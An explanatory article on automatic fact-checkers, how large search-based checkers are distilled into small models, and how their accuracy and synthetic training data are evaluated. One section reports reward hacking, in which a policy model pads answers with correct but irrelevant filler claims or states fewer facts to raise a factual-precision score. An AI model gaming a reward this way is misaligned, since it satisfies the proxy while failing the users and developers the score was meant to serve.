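# Small fact-checking models distilled from large search-based checkers

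## What an automatic fact-checker does, and what it means to distil one

An automatic fact-checker is a program that decides whether the available evidence supports each statement in a text. Demand for such programs grew with large language models, which write fluent prose that mixes correct statements with invented ones. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to compare short biographies written by ChatGPT with Wikipedia, and found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the individual facts. The work cost about $4 per biography, which is too expensive for checking millions of texts.

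The most thorough automatic fact-checkers break a text into claims, search for evidence on each one, and ask a large language model for a verdict. These search-augmented checkers are slow and expensive, so several research groups have trained much smaller models to reproduce their verdicts. These range from a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to a model of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The small checkers cost little to run, which makes them attractive as a source of training signal for other language models.

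### The four steps of checking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marta Lindqvist, an invented astronomer, and gets this answer: "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish astronomer who ran the Kalmar observatory. She discovered two comets there in 1931. Her work deserves to be better known."

A checker begins by extracting claims. A claim is a statement, usually a sentence or less, that a reader could check on its own. The opening sentence yields two claims, that she was a Swedish astronomer and that she ran the observatory. The next yields one about the comets, and the last yields none because it is an opinion. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) requires that the claims follow from the text and together cover everything checkable in it. There is less agreement on how finely to split the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that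 splitting has no natural end, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California eventually yields the claim that California exists. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method extracted about 20 claims from an average biography and another about 33.

The claim about the comets still contains "she" and "there". The next step, called decontextualization, rewrites it to stand alone: "Marta Lindqvist discovered two comets at the Kalmar observatory in 1931." Replacing the pronouns is often not enough. Gunjal and Durrett use the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A claim that "Ann Jansson" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships can match evidence about someone else of that name, so the rewritten claim has to mention football. Adding too much detail also causes problems, because the evidence must then support the detail as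 well as the original point. In an experiment on 812 claims, Gunjal and Durrett wrote evidence that supported the core of a claim but left out an added detail. A loose rewriting prompt changed about 13% of all the claims from supported to unsupported, and a stricter prompt changed about 4%. After reading those cases, they attributed nearly three quarters of the changes under the loose prompt, and under half of those under the stricter one, to the added detail.

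Missing context can also change a verdict even when it is clear who the claim is about. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence reporting that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the search may return articles in which Smith opposes regulation of health care, and the checker then rejects a correct sentence. Under the test they propose, missing context matters if supplying it would change the verdict.

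The checker then sends each claim as a query to a search engine or an index of Wikipedia and collects the passages it returns. The text a checker judges a claim against is called a grounding document. Sometimes the user supplies it, as when the task is to check a summary against the report it summarizes, and no search is needed. For Lindqvist, suppose the search finds an encyclopedia entry that describes her as a Swedish astronomer and head of the Kalmar observatory, and credits her with one comet, found there in 1931.

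Finally, a model reads the claim and the document and gives a verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper behind a widely used family of small checkers, describes this step as a function M(D, c) that takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. The model produces a score, and a threshold, usually 0.5, turns the score into a verdict. If there are several documents, the claim is supported when at least one of them supports all of it. "Unsupported" can mean either that the document contradicts the claim or that it doesn't address it. The entry contradicts the claim about the second comet, but the verdict would be the same if the entry had never mentioned comets.

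Two of the three claims about Lindqvist pass, so the answer has a factual precision of 67%. If the extraction step had split the comet sentence into separate claims about the place, the year and the number, four of the five claims would have passed, and the same answer with the same evidence would have scored 80%.

Researchers divide the pipeline into steps in different ways. *ElementCheck* (2026) lists the usual stages as extraction, retrieval and verdict, and notes that one benchmark, Factcheck-Bench, evaluates decontextualization as a separate subtask.

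### Supported and true

A verdict describes a relation between a claim and a document. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for this relation by asking whether a reader can affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The source need not contain the statement word for word. If it gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, then according to that source he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge factuality, which would also require judging the quality of the source.

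In practice, a source can support a claim that is false. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, a chatbot that uses web search, had written that the 2014 film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia made the same claim, citing a news article that did not support it, while a table in Wikipedia correctly listed a single award. A checker given only the sentence would be right to answer "supported", even though the claim is false. A true claim can also be marked as not supported. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on the newspaper's page but omits it from Arbore's own, and the human annotators marked the claim as not supported.

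### How to score a checker

Researchers test a checker on claims that people have already labelled. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the labels, misleads when one label is much more common than the other, and *MiniCheck* notes that most statements by language models are correct. The usual remedy is balanced accuracy. It is the average of the true positive rate, the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the true negative rate, the share of unsupported claims that it rejects:

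balanced accuracy = ½ × (true positive rate + true negative rate)

If 80 of 100 claims are supported by their documents, a lenient checker might accept 76 of those 80 and reject 10 of the other 20. Its true positive rate is then 95%, its true negative rate 50%, and its balanced accuracy 72.5%. Its plain accuracy is 86%, even though it accepts half of the unsupported claims; these ten errors are false accepts. A program that always answered "supported" would have a plain accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

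Balanced accuracy can also hide important differences between checkers. A strict checker that accepts only 40 of the 80 supported claims and rejects 19 of the 20 unsupported ones gets the same 72.5% as the lenient checker. But 10 of the 86 claims the lenient checker accepts are unsupported, compared with only one of the 41 the strict checker accepts.

### Distillation

To distil a model is, in current usage, to train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model is the teacher and the smaller one the student. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the term comes from a narrower technique in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. If the teacher gives a claim a 90% chance of being supported and the student gives it 60%, training penalizes the difference through the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

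0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

The penalty falls to zero when the two agree. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) traces this technique to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and explains why many later methods abandoned it. Companies do not release the parameters of their best models, and teacher and student often divide text into different units, so their distributions are not directly comparable. Many students now learn from text that the teacher writes.

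For fact-checking, the teacher can label existing claims, or it can write the training examples as well. *MiniCheck* does the second, because a developer may have no realistic examples for a teacher to label. "Distilled" is therefore a loose term, since a student may have learned from examples a large model invented without copying that model's verdicts on real ones.

Students also differ in how much of the pipeline they replace. Those that replace the least, such as the MiniCheck models, give only the verdict, while another program extracts the claims and finds the documents. The student in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) extracts the claims from an answer and judges them in a single pass, but it still needs search results. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no search during use. One model extracts the claims,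 and another scores each claim without any document, relying on what its parameters retain from training.

Most reports that a small checker "matches" a large one compare only their verdicts. Both models receive the same claims and documents, so neither has to search for evidence. *MiniCheck* makes this kind of comparison in its headline result, accuracy on a par with GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. An application that has to find its own evidence still incurs the cost of searching, and bad searches still introduce errors. Whether a small model can replace the whole pipeline has to be tested separately.

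### Why a reward has to be cheap

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. A reward function scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) states the usual objective, which is to maximize the reward r(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x while keeping the policy close to a reference model. In one common method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the training procedure compares their scores. If the reward is factual precision and four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, their mean is 0.7, so training makes the 0.9 answer more likely and the two 0.6 answers less likely.

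Each of those answers needs a score. VeriScore, the search-augmented checker that Rajendhran and colleagues used as their teacher, takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer and makes about 60 calls to models and search engines (14 to extract claims, 23 to search and 23 to judge). Li and colleagues scored 512 answers at each training step, eight for each of 64 prompts, and went through about 13,000 prompts twice. A run of that size would need more than twelve million calls with VeriScore as the reward. Li and colleagues also timed a reward in the style of FACTSCORE, with many requests running at once. At each step, the policy took 35 seconds to write its answers and the reward took 1,056 seconds to score them. Their own reward, which does no searching during training, took 127 seconds.

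With enough hardware, a laboratory can use a large model to compute rewards over many cases. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that this is impractical. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran VeriScore's operations in parallel and cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, with a 70-billion-parameter model giving the verdicts. But the checker occupied 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as the training itself, so a small checker still saves money.

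Any automatic reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and a policy can learn to increase the reward without doing what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximizes the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective.

### Three gaps between a high score and a good answer

When a small checker supplies the reward, the score can part from the goal at three points.

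The student sometimes disagrees with its teacher, accepting some claims the teacher would reject and rejecting some it would accept. Developers can measure this gap easily by running both systems on the same texts. Rajendhran and colleagues judged their student mainly by its agreement with its teacher, VeriScore. Close agreement shows that the student copies the teacher faithfully, but not that the teacher's verdicts are correct.

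The teacher's verdicts can also differ from what the evidence supports or from what is true. The teacher may misread a document, the search may return a page about a namesake, or the page may be wrong, as Wikipedia was about *Kick*. A student trained on the teacher's labels learns these mistakes too. Human labels provide an independent but imperfect standard. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found 117 wrong labels and 159 cases on which careful readers could disagree. In one of those 159 cases, the statement referred to the "Red Devils" and the document to "United". A reader who knows that both names can mean the football club Manchester United will conclude that the document supports the statement, while another reader will not.

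The last gap is between an answer whose claims are all supported and a good answer. Factual precision doesn't measure completeness or relevance. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case of irrelevance, in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question, and they saw a milder case in their early training runs. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Such facts are filler claims, which are supported and raise the score but are irrelevant to the question. A more accurate checker would not have helped, because the facts about immigration law were correct.

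## How large search-augmented checkers work and how often they are right

Most search-augmented checkers follow the pattern of FACTSCORE, SAFE and VeriScore. These three systems differ in what they count as a claim and where they search for evidence, which affects how much a check costs and which errors result.

### The three pipelines

Min and colleagues built FACTSCORE to check biographies against Wikipedia. A model first breaks the biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A retrieval program then finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each of these claims. The checker gives the verdict model the passages, the claim and the words "True or False?", and compares the probabilities of the two answers. A stricter version also requires each claim to pass a second test, in which another model hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how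 predictable it is.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google instead of Wikipedia so that it can check answers on any subject. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their version ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *HalluLens* (2025). After splitting the answer into claims, the model rewrites each claim to stand alone and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. By default, it searches five times per claim before giving a verdict, according to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*.

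Both systems treat every statement as something to check. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims. Their own checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the time and place details needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query. The verdict model receives the titles, links and snippets (the short extracts under each link) of up to ten results, and must find support for every part of the claim. When Song and colleagues asked three annotators which system's claims had the least uncheckable content, they chose VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore is still in use, for example in *Only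 Say What You Know*, which runs it with GPT-5.

### From verdicts to a score

FACTSCORE reports factual precision. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision P = S / T

An answer consisting of a single correct claim gets a perfect score. SAFE therefore adds a measure of recall, which is how much of the information that belongs in an answer is actually there. Nobody has a list of everything that belongs in an answer, so the developers choose a number K of supported claims that they consider enough:

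recall R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The second formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the score is zero if S is zero. Suppose K is 32, the value Song and colleagues used for LongFact, a set of prompts released with SAFE. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 80%, a recall of 75% and an F1@K of 77.4%. A longer answer with 32 supported claims out of 40 has the same precision but a recall of 100%, and scores 88.9%. Doubling its length, to 64 supported claims out of 80, leaves the score at 88.9%. At the same precision, the formula rewards longer answers until they reach K supported claims and does not penalize further length, even if the additional claims are filler.

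The choice of K has a large effect on the score. *HalluLens* gives GPT-4 Turbo's score on LongFact as 95.0 when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models they tested in a given domain, so a model's score depends partly on which other models were tested. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, replace K with a human count of the claims in each answer, and reduce recall when the number of supported claims is above or below that count. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, object that a single K is too lenient for simple questions and too strict for complex ones, and instead compare each answer with a list of reference facts. In one of their examples, a model was asked why English is not the official language of the United States. It replied, correctly, that the country had no official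 language at the federal level, but gave no reason, and the answer scored 100% for precision and 34% for recall.

### What a check costs

Wan and colleagues worked out how many model calls and searches each pipeline needs to check an answer with N sentences and M claims, with q searches per claim. The last column applies their formulas to an answer with 20 sentences and 40 claims.

| Checker | Model calls | Web searches | 20 sentences, 40 claims |
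|---|---|---|---|
| FACTSCORE | N + M | none | 60 calls |
| SAFE | N + (3 + q)M | qM | 340 calls, 200 searches (q = 5) |
| VeriScore | N + M | qM | 60 calls, 40 searches (q = 1) |

SAFE calls a language model three times per claim, to rewrite the claim, check its relevance and give a verdict, and once more for each search query. FACTSCORE searches a local copy of Wikipedia instead of the web. It puts all the passages for a claim into one prompt, so it needs only one verdict call per claim. The biographies that Min and colleagues studied averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model that wrote them. With five passages per claim, checking each passage separately would take 130 to 205 calls per biography.

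In practice SAFE's disadvantage is greater than the table suggests, because it also extracts more claims. On the same set of answers, *ElementCheck* counted an average of 94 claims per answer for SAFE and 34 for VeriScore. At five searches per claim, SAFE would search 470 times for each answer. (*ElementCheck* recorded only 94 searches, which suggests a lighter setting.)

Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer without running steps in parallel, while FACTSCORE took 40 seconds and cost $0.02. VeriScore takes about 100 seconds per answer. Using it with the best models of 2024, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on checking 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. Model prices have since fallen steeply, but a cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of searching. In *FIRE* (2024), SAFE took more than four hours to check 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini, a small and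 inexpensive model. The searches cost $2.93 and the model calls $0.43, so even a free verdict model would have saved only about an eighth of the total.

### How often the verdicts agree with people

Min and colleagues validated FACTSCORE by comparing its average scores with those of human annotators. The annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a precision of 58.3%, and the best automatic version gave 58.7%. This close match is weak evidence that individual verdicts are right, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average. For InstructGPT, whose human score was 42.5%, a program that guessed at random would have been only 7.5 points off. When used as the checker, ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the smaller model they also tried. But its errors were mostly wrong acceptances, so its average scores were often further from the human ones.

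To test individual verdicts, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies, and took the majority vote as the correct answer. FACTSCORE agreed with it on 70.0% of the claims and SAFE on 84.5%. Much of FACTSCORE's shortfall came from looking at a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it was reading the page of an actor, Lanny Flaherty, and the fact appears on the film's page. Zhao and colleagues' own checker tries Wikipedia first and makes one Google search if that fails. It reached 89.3% at about a seventh of SAFE's cost, so SAFE's five searches per claim seem to add little.

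SAFE's developers had reported a lower figure, 72% agreement with human annotators on about 16,000 claims, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. They then re-examined 100 of the disagreements, a random sample according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*, and concluded that SAFE was right in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been correct on about 93% of all the claims and the annotators on at most 79%. Both figures may be too high, because SAFE and the annotators can make the same mistake. The comparison also favoured SAFE, because the labels came from the FACTSCORE study, whose annotators had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to the developers' term "superhuman",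 which he said might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

Agreement figures like these don't show how many false claims a checker catches. *FIRE* reports the two kinds of error separately for SAFE running on GPT-4o, with claims from three benchmarks. SAFE accepted between 80% and 90% of the true claims, but rejected only 77% of the false ones on one benchmark and 60% on each of the other two. Its balanced accuracy was therefore between 70% and 83%. In *FIRE*'s own pipeline, removing search reduced the share of false claims GPT-4o caught from 71% to 54% on the first benchmark, but hardly changed it on the others. GPT-4o could evidently judge many of the benchmark claims without looking anything up.

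The most informative recent test of VeriScore is in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reran methods for training models to be factual. Two of its authors labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two annotators agreed with each other on only 78%. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If VeriScore accepts 80 of an answer's 100 claims, these rates imply that about 78 of the accepted claims and seven of the rejected ones are supported, so the answer scores 80% when it should score about 85%. These rates probably overstate VeriScore's accuracy somewhat, because claims on which two careful people agree tend to be easier.

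Agreement was much lower on scientific claims. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field judged 958 claims, and VeriScore matched them on 69%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27. The annotators relied mainly on the snippets VeriScore had found, so even these figures may be too high.

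*ElementCheck* tested complete pipelines, including claim extraction, on 5,020 human-labelled sentences and two smaller collections of scientific answers. With GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore averaged 64.5% balanced accuracy and SAFE averaged 53.5%, which is barely better than guessing. These results are lower than those in *FIRE*, partly because the checkers had to extract the claims themselves and partly because SAFE ran on a weaker model. VeriScore did no better with a stronger model, averaging 63.7% with GPT-5.1, although the two runs did not produce verdicts for exactly the same sentences.

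### Where the pipelines go wrong

Many claims fail because the search results contain too little evidence to decide them. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the results VeriScore had found. The results supported 176 of the claims and contradicted only nine. For 128 others, at least one part of the claim had no evidence for or against it. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the undecided claims as unsupported, so most of its rejections mean that the search did not settle the matter. One of the undecided claims was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result covered both stuffed tigers and that period, and Song and colleagues could not settle the question even after searching extensively themselves.

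Wan and colleagues found that the snippets average only 24 words, while the pages behind them average about 7,000. Their checker, FaStfact, therefore downloads the full pages and gives the verdict model the most relevant passages. In their example, the claim was that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore found growth figures only for other periods and returned a verdict of not enough evidence. FaStfact found a table showing that annual sales rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and correctly rejected the claim. The reason it gave was poor, however. It cited the variation in growth from year to year, but the claim is wrong because average growth was about 37%. Both verdicts count as unsupported, so the example makes no difference to a precision score. Full pages matter more for true claims that the snippets fail to confirm.

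FaStfact saves money by letting the model judge claims from memory when it is confident, and by extracting claims from long passages at once. It used about 5,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer, compared with 23,000 for VeriScore and 50,000 for SAFE. In Wan and colleagues' test on 400 answers, it also came closest to the human scores, averaging 0.780 against 0.792. But annotators produced the human scores by correcting FaStfact's own output, which gave it an advantage over the other checkers. It was less accurate on the hardest material. For biographies, it averaged 0.677, while the human scores averaged 0.522. *ElementCheck* compared FaStfact with VeriScore, using GPT-4o-mini, on 2,468 sentences that both had covered, and found a balanced accuracy of 65% for FaStfact and 74% for VeriScore.

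Giving a checker more evidence can make it accept more unsupported sentences. *ElementCheck* reports that the model in its verdict step rejected 16% of unsupported sentences when it read ten snippets, 11% with twenty, and 9% with passages from full pages. Overall accuracy stayed between 77% and 80% because most of the sentences were supported. A second, targeted round of searching, with a separate rewritten query for each undecided part of a sentence, raised the rejection rate for unsupported sentences from 16% to 52%.

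The source of the evidence can matter more than any of this. In the VeriScore audit, rechecking claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points for training methods that produced long answers, and it changed the ranking of the methods. Some of the drop presumably comes from true details that Wikipedia leaves out, as FACTSCORE's mistakes do, but the full drop is about four times the five-point correction in the example above.

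Other errors arise before the search begins. Wan and colleagues reviewed the 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one answer about types of knowledge and found problems with 39. Some were too vague to check, such as "The implications are significant", and many repeated one another. Repetition distorts the score because a fact that appears in four claims counts four times in both S and T.

Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 prompts. The annotators judged 12.7% of the claims to be incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer predicted what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE reduced this to the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more". SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 relations between facts per answer, such as one event causing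 another.

Claims that link two facts are hard to check, whether they are split or kept whole. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker that splits the sentence can confirm the victory and the reputation without checking whether one led to the other. VeriScore keeps such a claim whole, but search results seldom address the connection directly, so it often labels long claims of this kind unsupported.

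VeriFact, Liu and colleagues' checker, adds a repair step to SAFE's extraction. Three models check for incomplete claims and missing relations, and a flag from any one of them triggers a repair. Together they found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations that people had identified. A model then restores the lost context or writes a new claim stating the relation. This reduced missing relations from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer on a set chosen because such problems were common in it.

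Liu and colleagues compared verdicts before and after people repaired the incomplete claims by hand. About a quarter of the repaired claims received a different verdict. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted than before, so the defects had made answers look more accurate than they were. If the same rate applied to the 12.7% of claims that were incomplete in the first sample, repairs would change about 3% of all verdicts, which is small compared with how often checkers and people disagree.

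Some of the labels a student model learns from such a system will therefore be wrong, and the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. At the rates in the VeriScore audit, about a third of the claims labelled "unsupported" would have adequate support, while only 3% of the "supported" labels would be wrong. If a student correctly accepted some of the claims its teacher had wrongly rejected, a test of agreement with the teacher would count those verdicts as mistakes.

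## How a large model writes the training data for a small checker

A small checker learns from thousands of claims, each paired with a document and a verdict. Many of the claims have to be wrong in ways that are easy to miss, and such errors are hard to collect. Annotators have to read many correct statements by language models for every wrong one. MiniCheck reports that its developers needed about 100 seconds to label one claim against a document that averaged under 200 words. Researchers have published human-labeled sets of real errors, but mostly reserve them for testing.

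Larger training sets exist for entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, but their examples are too simple. A sentence written by a language model often states several facts, and the evidence for a single fact may be spread over several sentences. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview in which one speaker reports that airlines blame their delays on weather and labour problems, and the other accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A model's summary said that experts disagreed with the airlines on both points. One of the summary's four facts is wrong, and a checker can find the error only by reading the two speakers' remarks together. Developers therefore have a large model write training examples with these features.

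### From a claim to documents

MiniCheck's claim-to-document method starts with about 400 claims, each a Wikipedia sentence that cites web articles. One claim is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. GPT-3.5 splits this claim into two facts, the number of people and the capacity. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the capacity, the two sentences are that the stadium used to hold 1,500 spectators and that a renovation doubled its capacity. GPT-4 then writes a short article that conveys all four sentences without stating the conclusion, so a checker has to double 1,500 to verify the claim.

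To create unsupported examples, GPT-4 writes four new articles, each leaving out one of the four sentences. If the sentence about the renovation is left out, nothing in the article shows that the stadium holds 3,000 people. The method also recombines the claim's facts into subclaims and pairs these with the articles. A claim with facts A and B has three subclaims: A, B, and both together.

| Article | A | B | A and B |
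|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | supported | supported | supported |
| Missing a sentence about A (two articles) | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| Missing a sentence about B (two articles) | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

The full article gives three supported pairs, and each of the four reduced articles gives one supported pair and two unsupported ones, for a total of 7 supported and 8 unsupported. A claim with n facts has 2ⁿ − 1 subclaims and 2n reduced articles, so the number of pairs grows quickly. A claim with three facts yields 25 supported and 24 unsupported pairs.

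Filtering reduces these numbers. GPT-4 checks whether the fact still follows from its one remaining sentence and the claim's other facts, and if it does, the developers discard the reduced article. They discarded 53% of the reduced articles, so one of the two sentences was often enough without the other. At that rate, an average of 1.9 reduced articles would remain for a two-fact claim, leaving about five supported pairs and four unsupported ones. By this estimate, 44% of the pairs are unsupported, close to the 42% in the finished set of about 7,000.

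### From documents to claims

Because GPT-4 invented these articles, the developers added a document-to-claim method that starts from about 300 real news stories. They cut each story into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarizes each chunk in one sentence. They split each summary into facts and form subclaims as before. Then they delete one sentence at a time from the chunk, and GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports each fact. A subclaim counts as supported only if the remaining text supports all its facts.

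GPT-4 also judges the facts against the story's other two chunks, which sometimes contain the same information in different words. In a story about the Hollywood strikes, GPT-4's summary of the middle chunk said that delays had dashed hopes for the 2024 box office and could cost $500 million. The opening chunk also supports this summary, with an estimated loss of $400 million to $600 million, but the last chunk does not. About 65% of the pairs made with this method are unsupported.

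The developers combined about 14,000 pairs from the two methods with 21,000 examples that earlier models had gotten wrong from ANLI, a human-written entailment set. They trained the small model on the news stories last, which worked better than mixing all the data. They suspect that ending with real documents keeps the model from fitting too closely to artificial ones.

### What a student learns from near-identical pairs

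In MiniCheck's training data, the same subclaim appears with both verdicts, next to articles that differ in one piece of information. The student model therefore can't separate the pair by topic, as it could if all the supported claims were about sport and all the unsupported ones about politics. Counting shared words is also of little use. In the stadium example, the article that omits the renovation still mentions the stadium and its capacity. To get both verdicts right, the student has to detect the missing information.

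The design still allows one shortcut. A student that accepted the single facts and rejected the combined claim, without reading any article, would get ten of the fifteen pairs in the table above right, because each single fact is supported in three of five cases and the combined claim in only one.

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether checkers stop accepting a claim when the document no longer supports it. They took supported claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and deleted a sentence so that the document no longer contained enough. AlignScore, an older small checker, had accepted about three quarters of the claims with the full documents, and it changed its verdict on only 18% of these after the deletion. A version of AlignScore fine-tuned on MiniCheck's data changed its verdict on 34% of the claims it had accepted. Training on near-identical pairs therefore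 helped, but the fine-tuned model still accepted about two thirds of those claims without enough evidence.

MiniCheck's developers also tried simpler ways of making training data. In one version GPT-4 wrote the supporting and unsupporting documents directly, and in another it inserted errors into correct summaries. Students trained on these data did poorly on held-out examples from the full methods, and the one trained on altered summaries did worse than chance on claim-to-document examples. This test favoured the full methods, which had also produced its examples. On a benchmark of real errors, removing all the synthetic data lowered the best student's balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 59.9%. Much of this drop came from a badly placed threshold. When the developers tuned the threshold for each dataset, the scores were 75.1% with the synthetic data and 69.1% without it.

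### Longer chains of reasoning

Later recipes try to make the examples harder or more like real ones. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the hops in a claim, meaning the links between people, places or things that a checker has to follow to verify it. Of the supported claims in MiniCheck's document-to-claim data, 71% needed only one hop and about 6% needed three or more. Of real sentences written by language models, between 43% and 51% needed only one hop, depending on the task, and 16% to 25% needed three or more. The comparison leaves out MiniCheck's claim-to-document data, and many of the document-to-claim examples are short because the method cuts claims down to single facts.

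To produce longer chains, Lei and colleagues have GPT-4o turn a document into a context graph, a network in which each link describes how two things are related. In an invented example, a document states that the astronomer Marta Lindqvist ran the Kalmar observatory, that the observatory owned a large telescope, and that a firm in Jena built the telescope. A program selects this chain of three links, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers all of it, such as "Lindqvist ran an observatory with a large telescope from Jena." To make an unsupported version, GPT-4o removes one randomly chosen link from the document. If it removes the link between the observatory and the telescope, the document still mentions everything in the claim but no longer shows that the observatory had the telescope.

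This method produced 2,068 examples from the documents MiniCheck had used. Lei and colleagues made another 14,646 from existing sets of multi-hop questions by turning each question and its answer into a statement. Adding both kinds to MiniCheck's training data raised average balanced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 points, depending on the underlying model. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller gains may be partly due to chance. In the deletion test, the DeBERTa version of their checker changed its verdict on 45% of the claims it had accepted, compared with 38% for MiniCheck's DeBERTa version. The RoBERTa version's figure was higher, at 54%, only because it had accepted fewer of the supported claims.

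To create training data for their checker, ClearCheck, Seo and colleagues link facts across documents. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it, and answers the question from another article. For example, it might take the fact that computers can execute programs from the article on computers, generate the question of what a program is, and find the answer in the article on computer programs. After several rounds, the model combines the facts into one statement. To make the statement unsupported, the procedure withholds some of the articles or changes a detail. The same model also writes the reasoning and answer that the 8-billion-parameter student learns to reproduce.

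Seo and colleagues compared a student trained on 57,000 ANLI examples with one trained on those plus 25,200 of the new examples. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

| Test set | ANLI only | ANLI and multi-hop data |
|---|---|---|
| CoverBench (complex claims, including tables) | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Hover (multi-hop claims about Wikipedia) | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 86.5 | 87.5 |
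| AggreFact (mostly claims by language models) | 80.8 | 81.1 |

The second student had 44% more training examples, which could explain some of the improvement. But extra data alone would probably have helped more evenly, and the large gains came on the two sets that require complex reasoning. Some of the gain on Hover may come from familiar material, since Hover also draws on Wikipedia. The 7.5-point gain on CoverBench is better evidence, because CoverBench draws on financial tables and other formats that look quite different from the training data.

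### Choosing the kinds of error

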